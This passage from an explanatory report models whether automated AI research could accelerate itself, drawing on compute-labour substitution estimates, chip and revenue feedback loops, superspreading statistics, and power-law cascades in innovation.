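| Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | none |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
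| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Apart from the last row, the results for a tenfold increase are fairly close together, while those for a thousandfold increase range from 2 to 330. So a laboratory that has seen AI triple the speed of its research would still know little about how large the speedup will eventually be.

The elasticity also changes the condition for a software-only explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. If the elasticity is above one, progress accelerates when the returns ratio r is above one, as in the standard model. If it is exactly one and the inputs have equal weight, r must be above two, because labour supplies only half of the research effort. If it is below one, research effort has a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as research advances. Research could still speed up a great deal before reaching that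 ceiling.

### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the choices of four AI companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If labour and compute were complements, the companies would have spent a growing share of their research budgets on staff, to keep labour from becoming the bottleneck. But the share fell, which implies that labour and compute are substitutes, with an elasticity of 2.58.

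A result from a small experiment may not hold for a very large model, so Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share on compute, as one would expect if labour is of little use without large experiments. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

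The first estimate therefore allows for an explosion on fixed hardware, and the second practically rules it out. Neither deserves much confidence, because they rest on 27 annual observations and the companies do not publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments, the input in the second estimate, the same for every company and year. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

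The ratio may also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three.

The question is still open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a more recent model but leaves compute for experiments to future research. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. These reports would allow much better estimates.

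### Getting more out of each experiment

Epoch AI has argued that a software-only explosion might fizzle early, using an elasticity of 0.7 from US manufacturing as an example. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that this elasticity would limit AI research to about six times its current speed, however many AI researchers a laboratory ran. It argues that the manufacturing figure is a poor guide because the studies behind such estimates typically compare firms or years in which the ratio of labour to capital differs by a factor of about two. An explosion would change that ratio by factors of thousands.

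The manufacturing studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. A better researcher can design a more informative experiment, or stop one early when it is clearly failing. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. These are only a few people's guesses, but they concern an improvement in researcher quality, which is the kind of change better AI would bring.

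Software progress can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the supply of experiments grows along with the supply of labour. One objection is that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count. Forethought replies that the number of those the world can run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is strong evidence against perfect complements but weaker evidence against an elasticity of 0.7, because companies were also hiring many more researchers, who could have made up for part of the shortage.

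Forethought concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. The maximum speed is 32 times the current one at 0.83 and unlimited at 1. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone will have the same effect within a year as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute. The AI researchers interviewed for its *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck, but thought that AI could draw far more insight from the same compute. Their answers suggested that progress might become 2 to 20 times as fast.

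### Capability without enough hardware to run it

A shortage of chips can weaken the research loop, which lowers R_AI, or it can leave companies unable to deploy an AI that their software research has already made possible. Burtsev treats these effects separately and models only the second in the hardware scenarios. For those scenarios, Burtsev assumes that running ASI takes 100 times as much compute as running AGI and that available compute grows by 28% a year.

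At a recursive gain of 3, the software takes about 12 years to get from AGI to ASI. If the world has eight times the compute AGI needs when the software reaches AGI, hardware causes no delay. If it has only twice the compute AGI needs, ASI is deployed nearly 16 years after AGI by Burtsev's formula. If it has three quarters of what AGI needs, companies would have to wait about a year to deploy AGI and another 18 years to deploy ASI.

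Hardware would hold back a faster loop much more. At a gain of 15, the software gets from AGI to ASI in under half a year. Even with eight times the compute needed for AGI, companies would then need ten years to build enough hardware for ASI. The ten-year figure depends heavily on the assumed growth of 28% a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that chip supply has been growing 3.3-fold a year, at which rate the wait would be about two years.

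Burtsev's two effects would probably occur together. An AI that is too expensive to deploy can't do much research either, so its abilities would add little to the next model and R_AI would fall. The scenarios leave this out, so they probably understate how much a hardware shortage would slow the loop.

### Loops that enlarge the supply

The analysis so far assumes that the supply of hardware is fixed or grows independently of AI. But AI can help design and make chips, and companies can spend their AI revenue on more of them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares three feedback loops and gives rough odds that each would accelerate by itself after full automation.

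| What AI improves | Longest wait in each cycle | Chance of accelerating by itself | Possible improvement before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, to train a new model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months, to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years, to build new factories | 80% | 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

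Forethought considers the slowest loop the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build twice as many factories and robots, so output roughly keeps pace with input, and any improvement in the robots raises output further. With new algorithms, output may not keep pace with input. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together and 90% for all three loops.

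A software explosion that ran short of compute could therefore start again later. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold before progress slows, and new chips and factories later set off a second acceleration. A TRIGA reactor that has shut itself down would similarly return to power as it cooled. Governments could mistake the pause for the end of the process, although the pause might also give them years to prepare.

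The loop through revenue is already running. Cunningham and colleagues add the strengths of such economic loops and the research loop, then check whether the total exceeds one. Suppose the research loop has a strength of 0.72, as in the earlier example. If revenue spent on training compute and data adds 0.2, and revenue spent on compute for research adds another 0.2, the total is 1.12 and progress accelerates, even though research alone (0.72) and spending alone (0.4) each fall below one.

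The acceleration could be slow even if the total is above one. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the research loop, and they concentrate on the research loop when they fit their model to data. A single company can get more chips by outbidding its rivals, but the industry as a whole can't get more until someone builds more factories and power stations. Cunningham and colleagues also note that limits on power, capital or economic growth may slow the growth of compute.

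### What could break the loop apart

Disassembly has no clear counterpart in AI research. In an exploding mass of uranium, the energy from fission directly destroys the arrangement of material that keeps the reaction going. A better training algorithm does not similarly destroy the chips it runs on or the company that owns them.

The most likely counterparts to disassembly are political. Forethought does not include regulation or conflict in its odds, but says they would lower the chance of acceleration. Chan and colleagues warn that a country might take pre-emptive action if it feared a rival's AI was about to give that rival a decisive military advantage. An attack that destroyed data centres would be the closest match, because the reaction's growth would have provoked the destruction of its own equipment.

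Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments consider limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, and ways to pause particular research in data centres. These measures are more like control rods, because they slow the reaction without destroying anything and governments can reverse them.

Political responses also depend on people noticing the growth and deciding to act, whereas uranium flies apart whether or not anyone notices. Companies could automate much of their research out of public view, so governments might respond only after most of the acceleration had happened. A false alarm could also lead governments to stop a research loop that was still subcritical.

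## Superspreading and research led by rare breakthroughs

Models of AI research usually use a single average to describe how much further improvement each improvement leads to. But two processes with the same average can behave very differently. If every patient infects one or two other people, an outbreak grows steadily. If most patients infect nobody and a few infect dozens, the average can be the same, but the outbreak will probably die out. If it survives, it will grow much faster at first than the steady outbreak.

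Epidemiologists call those few patients superspreaders. In *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (2005), James Lloyd-Smith and three colleagues used contact-tracing records for eight diseases to measure how unevenly people pass on infections. They gave each patient an individual reproduction number, the number of people that patient would infect on average. They assumed these numbers follow a gamma distribution with mean R, which can be tightly bunched or extremely skewed. Chance then determines how many people each patient actually infects.

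The resulting counts follow a negative binomial distribution, with mean R and variance R + R²/k. The dispersion parameter k, which is unrelated to the k of nuclear reactors, is lower when infectiousness is more uneven. When k is very large, everyone is almost equally infectious and the distribution is close to Poisson. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues estimated a k of 0.16 for the respiratory disease SARS in Singapore in 2003. In their fitted distribution, 73% of patients had an individual reproduction number below 1, and 6% had a number above 8.

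*The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases* (Nielsen, Sneppen and Simonsen, 2023) gives a k of 0.1 to 0.2 for COVID-19 and about 1 or more for influenza. The meta-analysis *Superspreading of SARS-CoV-2* pooled data on 9,591 COVID-19 patients and estimated k at 0.27. Two thirds of those patients infected nobody, and 3% infected more than five people.

### Rarer but more explosive

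As with family lines, the chance that an outbreak dies out is the smallest solution of x = f(x). For the negative binomial distribution, the generating function is

f(x) = (1 + R(1 − x)/k)^(−k).

The table shows the results at R = 1.5.

| Dispersion parameter k | Patients who infect nobody | Chance of dying out from one case | Chance of dying out from ten cases | Average size of surviving outbreaks, as a multiple of Rⁿ |
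|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (Poisson) | 22% | 42% | 0.02% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 40% | 67% | 2% | 3.0 |
| 0.27 | 60% | 85% | 19% | 6.5 |
| 0.16 | 69% | 90% | 34% | 9.9 |

The expected size of generation n is Rⁿ in every row, so when only one outbreak in ten survives, the survivors must eventually average about ten times Rⁿ. Most of them survive because a superspreader caught the disease early. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues therefore describe outbreaks of diseases that spread unevenly as rarer but more explosive.

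An outbreak with a high reproduction number can still be likely to die out if transmission is very uneven. At R = 3, an outbreak has a 24% chance of surviving if the dispersion parameter k is 0.16, compared with 94% if offspring follow a Poisson distribution. The 24% figure comes from Lloyd-Smith and colleagues, and *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* reproduces it with a separate model.

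### A few large changes in algorithms

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that progress in AI research has also been uneven. To learn which inventions reduced the computation needed to train language models between 2012 and 2023, they replaced individual components of a small modern model with older versions and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same performance. Most components made little difference. A newer way of encoding word order improved efficiency by 44%, a newer activation function by 17%, and the choice of learning-rate schedule by less than 5%.

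Two changes were much more valuable, because their benefits grew with the amount of computation. The larger was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time. In the fitted curves, each tenfold increase in computation roughly doubles the transformer's advantage. The other was a 2022 correction to how developers divide computation between enlarging a model and training it on more text.

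| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 levels of computation | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and training text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale, so two successive doublings count twice as much as one. The total gain was much lower at small scales, and may have been only 20-fold over the decade with about a millionth of the computation.

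The 3,360-fold figure is very uncertain because it is extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Changing the estimated difference between the two designs' scaling curves by 25% changes the total to between 485-fold and nearly 36,000-fold, though the two large changes account for most of the gain across that range. An earlier study estimated the total at 22,000-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Even if many small improvements explain that whole factor, the two large changes would still account for about 70% of the gain.

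The transformer could also be counted as several inventions instead of one event, because its central mechanism, attention, had already appeared in translation systems in 2014. That would divide the credit among them.

Financial returns from inventions are similarly uneven. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology policy for a world of skew-distributed outcomes*, found that the top tenth of inventions earned between 48% and 93% of total returns in eight data sets. This is only supporting evidence, because an invention can earn high returns without leading to further inventions.

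### Many small steps

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model as fast as possible, is evidence against the view that rare breakthroughs lead research. In April, METR (2026) classified all 77 records by how original the idea behind each one was. Together the records made training 31 times as fast. Routine changes and moderately difficult adaptations accounted for a 21-fold speedup, or about 89% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. On average, each record improved on the one before by less than 5%.

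But the contest fixes the size of the model and began with a transformer, so it leaves out the kind of change that mattered most in the longer history. Gundlach examined the same records in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* and found none that clearly became more valuable with scale. The small steps also depended on larger discoveries made elsewhere. Techniques that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries produced a 6.7-fold speedup.

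Better training data may be another source of gradual progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared datasets and model designs from 2019 with recent ones and found that, in small models, the newer data helped more than the newer designs. Gundlach and colleagues did not test datasets, so their 88% for the two large changes is probably too high. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats data quality and a handful of scale-dependent inventions as possible explanations for much of the measured progress.

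The two bodies of evidence are compatible, because small steps can account for most of the progress within a design while rare design changes account for most of it over a decade in which computation grows enormously. A six-month forecast should therefore rely more on the speedrun, and a ten-year forecast more on the longer history.

It is less clear how far the longer history applies to a loop running on fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. If compute stopped growing in that model, capability would eventually stop growing too, however good the algorithms became. But they also suggest that, because companies kept building larger models, researchers may have found inventions that work best at large scale. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers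 would have more reason to look for other kinds.

### What a quiet period hides

If rare events supply most of the growth, a measurement taken between them will be too low. Suppose 99 of every 100 research ideas lead to 0.8 further ideas each, on average, and the hundredth leads to 70. The true multiplication factor is about 1.5. Someone who follows 50 ideas has a 60% chance of missing the exceptional ones and would then estimate a factor of 0.8, which is subcritical. If the 50 include one exceptional idea, the estimate is about 2.2.

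The estimate of 0.8 would describe those observations accurately, but it would be unreliable for predicting the next few years. Tracking more ideas helps only if the sample is large enough to include several exceptional ones. For AI, that could require decades of records, and by then research conditions would have changed.

Growth in computation can also produce a smooth curve of algorithmic progress during years in which nobody invents anything important. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains ever larger models of one fixed design. Its algorithms would appear to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because the design's advantage over LSTMs grows with scale, but would show no improvement when measured against ordinary transformers of the same size.

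### Parallel lines and uneven timing

A field that pursues many ideas at once is unlikely to lose them all. At R = 1.5 and a k of 0.16, an outbreak that starts with one case dies out 90% of the time, but one that starts with a hundred dies out about once in 40,000 times. *Multi-scale modelling reveals that early super-spreader events are a likely contributor to novel variant predominance* finds that a new COVID variant is likely to keep spreading once it has infected about a hundred people. Having many research projects gives less protection than having many cases, because projects can fail together.

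The size of the outbreak stays hard to predict even with a hundred initial cases. It typically ends up 46% above or below its expected size, compared with 14% if offspring counts followed a Poisson distribution. A difference of 46% is about one generation of growth at R = 1.5, so the outbreak may reach a given size roughly a generation early or late. In research, one generation could be months or years.

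The time until a breakthrough is even more uncertain. If each of a hundred teams has a 1 in 500 chance of making one in any year, the average wait is five years, with a 14% chance of waiting more than ten. Doubling the number of teams halves the average wait, but the chance of waiting more than twice the average is still 14%. Once one team succeeds, the others are likely to copy its method, as they did with the transformer, so the whole field may speed up together.

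### If AI is better at small optimisations

Several measurements suggest that AI agents have been better at small optimisations than at larger inventions. In July, METR (2026) compared what agents and people achieve on the NanoGPT speedrun for the same money. People need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. METR looked for the budget at which people become the better investment, which it calls the expenditure horizon, and gave agents more than $10,000 in its longest tests. The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, where people and agents both achieve a gain of a little over 1%. People do better with larger budgets.

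METR did not test any model newer than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, as The Decoder pointed out in *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. METR's method also works best where progress is regular, so it is least informative about research where breakthroughs matter most.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested invention more directly. They asked agents to invent a training technique as good as a recently published one in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper describing it. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments costing thousands of dollars. This is early evidence about a single technique. Meanwhile, AI has produced deep ideas in at least one field, mathematics. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* reports the November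 proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's internal models.

If AI made small improvements arrive ten times as fast but had no effect on breakthroughs, the overall speedup would depend on what share of progress comes from small improvements.

| Basis for the estimate | Share from small improvements | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction | 12% | 2.1 times |
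| The same, if small improvements explain the missing 6.5-fold gain | 28% | 3.5 times |
| METR's classification of the speedrun | 89% | 9 times |

These speedups would not last. As in the apple-picking model, agents would probably stall until people found a new design with more improvements to make. The benefits of each human breakthrough would arrive sooner, but the time between breakthroughs would stay much the same. Progress would come in bursts, and the loop could look supercritical during a burst and subcritical soon afterwards.

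Cunningham and colleagues call such bursts "growth spurts" and give another reason for them. Suppose training consists of two processes that each take half the computation, and AI can improve only one. Making that process 100 times as efficient reduces the total computation by slightly less than half, and improving it further can save little more.

### If AI is good at both

AI that was also good at breakthroughs would shorten the waits between them. If AI made breakthroughs ten times as frequent, an average gap of five years would shrink to six months. The gaps would still be uneven, but a run of bad luck would last months instead of years. Each breakthrough would also give agents new small improvements to make, and those could help produce the next breakthrough. The bursts of progress might then come so close together that they merged into continuous acceleration.

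Limits on computation could still slow both the discovery of breakthroughs and the gains from using them. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an invention whose value grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, or even make a small model worse. An AI might propose a hundred new architectures in a day, but finding out which one should replace the transformer could take large training runs.

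Governments might have little warning of the change. If a laboratory's agents had produced only small improvements for years, its loop could be well below the threshold, and nobody could tell from its records whether the next model could make larger discoveries. Tests like Owen and Bye's could provide earlier evidence if researchers ran them on each new model, using a range of recent inventions that the model had not seen.

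## Cascades near the threshold and power laws in innovation

Progress can come in bursts even if all ideas are equally promising. When the multiplication factor is close to one, chance alone produces long periods with few discoveries and occasional periods with many.

Call an event and all its descendants a cascade. Below the threshold the average cascade has 1/(1 − m) events, but few cascades are anywhere near that size. To find how sizes vary, note that every event in a cascade except the first is the offspring of exactly one other, so n events have n − 1 offspring between them. The order also matters. Three events with two, zero and zero offspring form a cascade of three if the first event has the two offspring, but if the first has none, the cascade ends immediately. Exactly one in n rotations of such a list works, so the probability of a cascade of size n is

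P(n) = (1/n) × (chance that n events have n − 1 offspring in total).

The exact formula in *On the robustness of scale invariance in SOC models* has this form.

At m = 1, n events have n offspring on average, with a typical deviation of σ√n, where σ² is again the variance of the number of offspring. The chance of getting exactly n − 1 is therefore about 0.4/(σ√n), and dividing by n gives

P(n) ≈ 0.4/(σn^(3/2)).

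This is a power law, which means that multiplying the size by ten always divides the probability by about 32. Adding up the probabilities of all sizes from n up gives the chance of a cascade with at least n events, about 0.8/(σ√n). A cascade of at least 1,000 events is therefore about a third as likely as one of at least 100, and a cascade of at least 100,000 is about a third as likely as one of at least 10,000.

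Just below the threshold, n events have mn offspring on average, which is (1 − m)n too few to sustain the cascade. Chance can easily make up this shortfall while it is smaller than the typical deviation of about √n, but not once n is well above 1/(1 − m)². The power law therefore holds up to a cutoff, beyond which the decline is exponential. Zapperi, Lauritsen and Stanley, in *Self-Organized Branching Processes*, derive a cutoff of about 2/(1 − m)² for a process in which each event has either two offspring or none. That is about 200 events at m = 0.9, 20,000 at m = 0.99 and two million at m = 0.999, while the average cascade size rises only from 10 to 100 to 1,000.

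The table shows the results for Poisson offspring.

| m | At least 10 events | At least 100 | At least 1,000 | At least 10,000 | Typical largest of 1,000 cascades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19% | 1.7% | 0.001% | practically never | 400 |
| 0.99 | 25% | 7% | 1.7% | 0.17% | 17,000 |
| 1 | 26% | 8% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 1.3 million |
| 1.1 | 33% | 19% | 18% | 18% | never ends |

In every row except the last, more than half the cascades have only one or two events. At m = 0.9, cascades of at least a hundred events make up 1.7% of all cascades but contain about a third of all events. Someone watching such a process would see almost nothing happen for a while, then a burst far larger than anything before it, and might well look for a special cause.

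The exponent of 3/2 is the same for any offspring distribution with finite variance. *Field-theoretic approach to the universality of branching processes* (2018) finds it for two quite different distributions, and *A universal route from avalanches in mean-field models with random fields* (2025) connects the same mathematics to simple models of magnets and of breaking bundles of fibres. The cutoff, however, does depend on how uneven the offspring numbers are. At m = 0.9, it rises from about 190 events to about 1,300 if they are as uneven as in the SARS outbreak.

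### The sandpile

A power law with no visible cutoff requires m to be extremely close to one, which seems unlikely to happen by chance. A reactor stays near that value only because operators or automatic controls keep adjusting its rods. In *Self-Organized Criticality*, Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987) proposed that some systems reach the critical point by themselves, and used a pile of sand as their example.

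In their computer model, each cell of a square grid holds a whole number of grains. A cell with more than three grains topples, giving one to each of its four neighbours. Suppose two neighbouring cells have three grains each and a new grain lands on the first. It now has four, so it topples and brings the second up to four. The second then topples and returns one grain to the first. Grains that cross the edge of the grid are lost.

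Bak and colleagues started with far too many grains on every cell, let the pile collapse until nothing moved, and then disturbed one cell at a time to see how far the effects spread. In the more familiar version, grains are dropped one by one on random cells, each after the previous avalanche has finished. Few cells are ready to topple when the pile is sparse, so avalanches die out early and grains accumulate. As the pile becomes crowded, avalanches reach the edge and carry many grains off. The pile settles at a density where, on average, one grain leaves for each grain added.

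Zapperi and colleagues turned this into a branching process. An active site topples with some probability and then activates two others, so m is twice that probability. No avalanche can last longer than a fixed number of generations, and sites still active at the end represent grains falling off the edge. After each avalanche, the probability of toppling changes by

(1 − number of grains lost)/(number of sites).

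A pile limited to ten generations has 2,047 sites and loses an average of m¹⁰ grains per avalanche. At m = 0.9 it loses 0.35 grains for each grain added, so the pile grows and m rises. At m = 1.1 it loses 2.6, so the pile shrinks and m falls. Additions and losses balance only at m = 1. The fluctuations that Zapperi and colleagues measured imply that m typically differs from 1 by about 0.02 in a pile of this size, and by less in larger piles.

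The process needs no tuning by hand, but according to *How self-organized criticality works*, it becomes critical only in the limit where grains arrive very slowly and none disappear inside the pile. If one toppling in a hundred destroyed a grain, avalanches could average at most a hundred topplings, because only one grain arrives per avalanche. *Self-organized branching processes: Avalanche models with dissipation* analyses piles with such losses, which organise themselves to a point below the threshold.

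The exponent of 3/2 also depends on the assumption that an avalanche never returns to a site it has already disturbed, but on a real grid it often does. Bak and colleagues measured exponents of 0.98 in two dimensions and 1.35 in three, and *Scale Invariant Avalanches* (2011) explains that 3/2 applies only above four dimensions. Experiments with real sand have found power laws in some piles but not in others.

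### Innovation as percolation

*A percolation model of innovation in complex technology spaces* (Silverberg and Verspagen, 2005) applied similar ideas to technology. Percolation theory studies how water gets through porous ground. If the cells of a grid are each open with a low probability, the open cells form small isolated pockets, but as the probability rises they join into a continuous path across the grid. On a large square grid, this happens when about 59% of cells are open.

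In the innovation model, each cell on the grid is a technology, open if it could work and closed if it could not. Height represents performance. Firms search at random near the best technology in use, and they can discover a cell before anyone knows how to reach it from existing technology. A discovered cell becomes usable when a chain of discovered cells connects it to the bottom of the grid.

Large innovations can occur without large discoveries. Suppose firms have already found twenty connected cells but cannot use them because one more cell is missing. Discovering that cell, which is no harder than discovering the others, makes all twenty usable together. Mustillo (2026), in *Building a FAIR, linked, and open data ecosystem*, retells Silverberg and Verspagen's example of the bicycle, which began in 1818 as a machine that riders pushed along with their feet. A chain, gears and pedals came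 together in something like the modern design only in 1885.

Search can also deadlock if every cell within reach of the frontier is closed, however many open cells lie beyond. The working-paper version, *A Percolation Model of Innovation in Complex Technology*, reports that searching a wider area makes deadlock less likely and speeds up innovation, until widening it further no longer helps. When the share of open cells is near the critical value, the sizes of the largest innovations seem to follow a power law with infinite variance. At higher shares, a better fit is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve.

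The share of open cells in this model is a fixed property of technology that the modeller chooses, not a multiplication factor. The model shows how discoveries of similar difficulty can lead to innovations of very different sizes. But nothing in the basic model moves the share towards its critical value, so the model doesn't explain why technology would be near a threshold.

### Patents, citations and money

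Silverberg and Verspagen (2004), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, tested for power laws in several kinds of data, including citations of European and American patents and Harvard University's licence income. They estimated the tail index, which is the exponent of the power law for the chance of exceeding a given size. It was 3 to 5 for patent citations and about 0.7 for financial returns. For critical cascades, the index is 1/2, one less than the exponent of 3/2 for the chance of an exact size.

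In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) found a power-law exponent of 3.16, or a tail index of 2.16, for the number of citations that scientific papers published in 1981 had received by June 1997.

| What is counted | Tail index | How much rarer a tenfold larger value is |
|---|---|---|
| Events in a critical cascade | 0.5 | 3 times |
| Financial returns from patents | about 0.7 | 5 times |
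| Citations of scientific papers | 2.16 | 140 times |
| Citations of patents | 3 to 5 | 1,000 to 100,000 times |

Very large citation counts are thus much rarer than very large critical cascades. But this isn't evidence that research is far below the threshold, because a patent's citations are more like its direct offspring than its whole cascade. They leave out the patents that cite the citing patents, and so on. If citations did measure offspring, a tail index above 2 would mean that the number of offspring has finite variance, which is the condition for the 3/2 law to hold at the threshold.

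The index for financial returns is close to 1/2, but money is a poor measure of how many further discoveries an invention causes. An invention that earns nothing can lead to hundreds of others, and a very profitable one may lead to none. A direct test would require measuring the sizes of whole cascades, which means deciding which earlier discoveries each new one depends on.

### Stricter tests and other explanations

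A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, so for a long time researchers estimated its exponent by fitting a line to their plotted data. Clauset and colleagues tested this method on 10,000 values generated from a power law with an exponent of 2.5. Fitting lines to histograms of the values gave estimates between 1.2 and 1.5. A researcher hoping to find a critical branching process could therefore have found its exponent, 1.5, in data that no such process had produced.

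They recommend three steps. The first is to estimate the size above which the power law begins, and then its exponent by maximum likelihood, which finds the value that makes the data most probable. The second is to generate artificial data sets from the fitted law and check how often these fit a power law as poorly as the real data do. If this happens less than a tenth of the time, they reject the power law. The third is to compare the power law with alternatives, such as a lognormal.

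Of 24 data sets that people had claimed followed power laws, 17 passed the second step. Only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*, was a convincing power law after the third. For paper citations, the tests could not rule out a lognormal. Wildfires and Californian earthquakes, two common examples of self-organised criticality, failed the second step. However, a slightly subcritical process should produce a power law with a cutoff, so a pure power law is the wrong model to test for. A power law with a cutoff did fit the fires and earthquakes better than a pure one, but that does not identify the cause either.

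These comparisons are harder when the data cover a narrow range of sizes. Bak and colleagues' straight line covered a range of about a factor of 100. A cascade process at m = 0.99 would also look straight over that range, as would many lognormals. Clauset and colleagues warn that two such curves can differ greatly in their predictions about rare large events even when the data cannot distinguish them.

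Even a genuine power law can arise without a cascade. *Scale-free power-laws as interaction between progress and diffusion* finds one in the speeds of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and attributes it to exponential growth in both the top speed and the number of machines that reach any given speed once one machine has reached it. If both double every year, twice as many machines reach half the top speed as reach the top speed itself, four times as many reach a quarter of it, and so on, which is a power law. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* derives power laws from deliberate design, as when a forester places firebreaks to save the most timber.

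Sood, Mathieu and colleagues (2010) explain bursts differently in *The Interacting Branching Process as a Simple Model of Innovation*. In their model, every new invention can combine with every existing one, and in the simplest version inventions never become obsolete, so the multiplication factor rises as inventions accumulate. Suppose each pair yields 0.01 new inventions on average, and a field has 90 inventions, ten of them new. Ignoring chance, the next four generations bring about 9, 9, 10 and 11 new inventions, and the six after that bring about 15, 21, 34, 68, 181 and 813.

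The earlier example of ideas that combine in pairs had a critical size because old ideas dropped out after one generation. Sood and colleagues prove that there is no critical size when old inventions stay available. Even a single invention has some chance of starting an explosion, though the chance is tiny when combinations rarely work. Such an explosion keeps accelerating, whereas a cascade that grows large by chance at a constant m below one eventually dies away, though the two could look the same in the early generations.

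### What might hold AI research near the threshold

A self-organising system needs a force that raises the factor m when little is happening and lowers it after a large cascade. In AI research, investment that follows success does the reverse. A burst of discoveries attracts money for more chips and researchers, which may make the next burst larger. Reversing the sign of the correction in Zapperi and colleagues' equation makes m = 1 a point that the system moves away from.

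Depletion could push R_AI toward one. Researchers might use up the easy ideas opened by a burst, and new openings from other fields might slowly accumulate in quiet periods, like grains on a sandpile. For AI research this is conjecture. It would also require openings to arrive slowly compared with the cascades that use them, but laboratories start new projects all the time without waiting for the last burst to finish. In Burtsev's scenarios, R_AI rises past one and later falls back below it, with nothing to hold it at one.

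A later extension of the percolation model comes closest to testing the role of investment. In both versions of the extension, firms that innovate get larger research budgets. When each firm had to stay in its own region of technology, the sizes of innovations were roughly lognormal. When firms could move to wherever recent progress had been fastest, the sizes followed a power law over at least a hundredfold range, so the difference came from firms moving towards success. This supports the idea that crowding into promising areas can produce innovations of all sizes. However, the model has no AI that speeds up research, and a power law in its output does not prove that any multiplication factor is near one.

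### Reading a burst of discoveries

Suppose someone picks a new idea, traces what follows from it, and counts a hundred further discoveries. With Poisson offspring, the chance of a cascade at least that large is about 1.7% at m = 0.9, 7% at m = 0.99 and 19% at m = 1.1. Such a cascade is eleven times as likely at 1.1 as at 0.9, so it is good evidence against m being far below one. But it is less than three times as likely at 1.1 as at 0.99, so it is weak evidence of which side of the threshold the field is on.

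In practice, people usually notice a burst first and trace its origins afterwards, which makes the evidence much weaker. If a field starts a thousand cascades at m = 0.9, about 17 of them will reach a hundred events. An observer who hears only about the largest will see a cascade of around 400 events, even though the field is well below the threshold. Judging the burst requires a count of the ideas that led nowhere, which nobody publishes.

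A much larger cascade would be more informative, because one that reaches 10,000 events is about a hundred times as likely at m = 1.1 as at m = 0.99. But few research fields produce that many traceable discoveries, and m could change before a cascade grew that large.

A burst of discoveries may also come from a shared cause rather than a cascade. When AI systems solved dozens of open mathematical problems within a few months in 2026, many of the solutions could have come from the same few models without any solution leading to another. A discovery counts towards the multiplication factor only if an earlier discovery helped cause it.

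## Inferring a reproduction number from growth

In a new outbreak, epidemiologists seldom know who infected whom, just as historians of a field seldom know which discovery led to which. But epidemiologists have a daily count of new cases, so they estimate the reproduction number from how fast that count grows.

### From a growth rate to R

Calculating a reproduction number from a growth rate also requires the generation interval, the time from a person's own infection to an infection they cause. If cases double every week, each patient could be infecting two people after one week or four people after two weeks. This interval varies, so epidemiologists use a distribution, g(a), which gives the share of infections that occur a days after the infector caught the disease.

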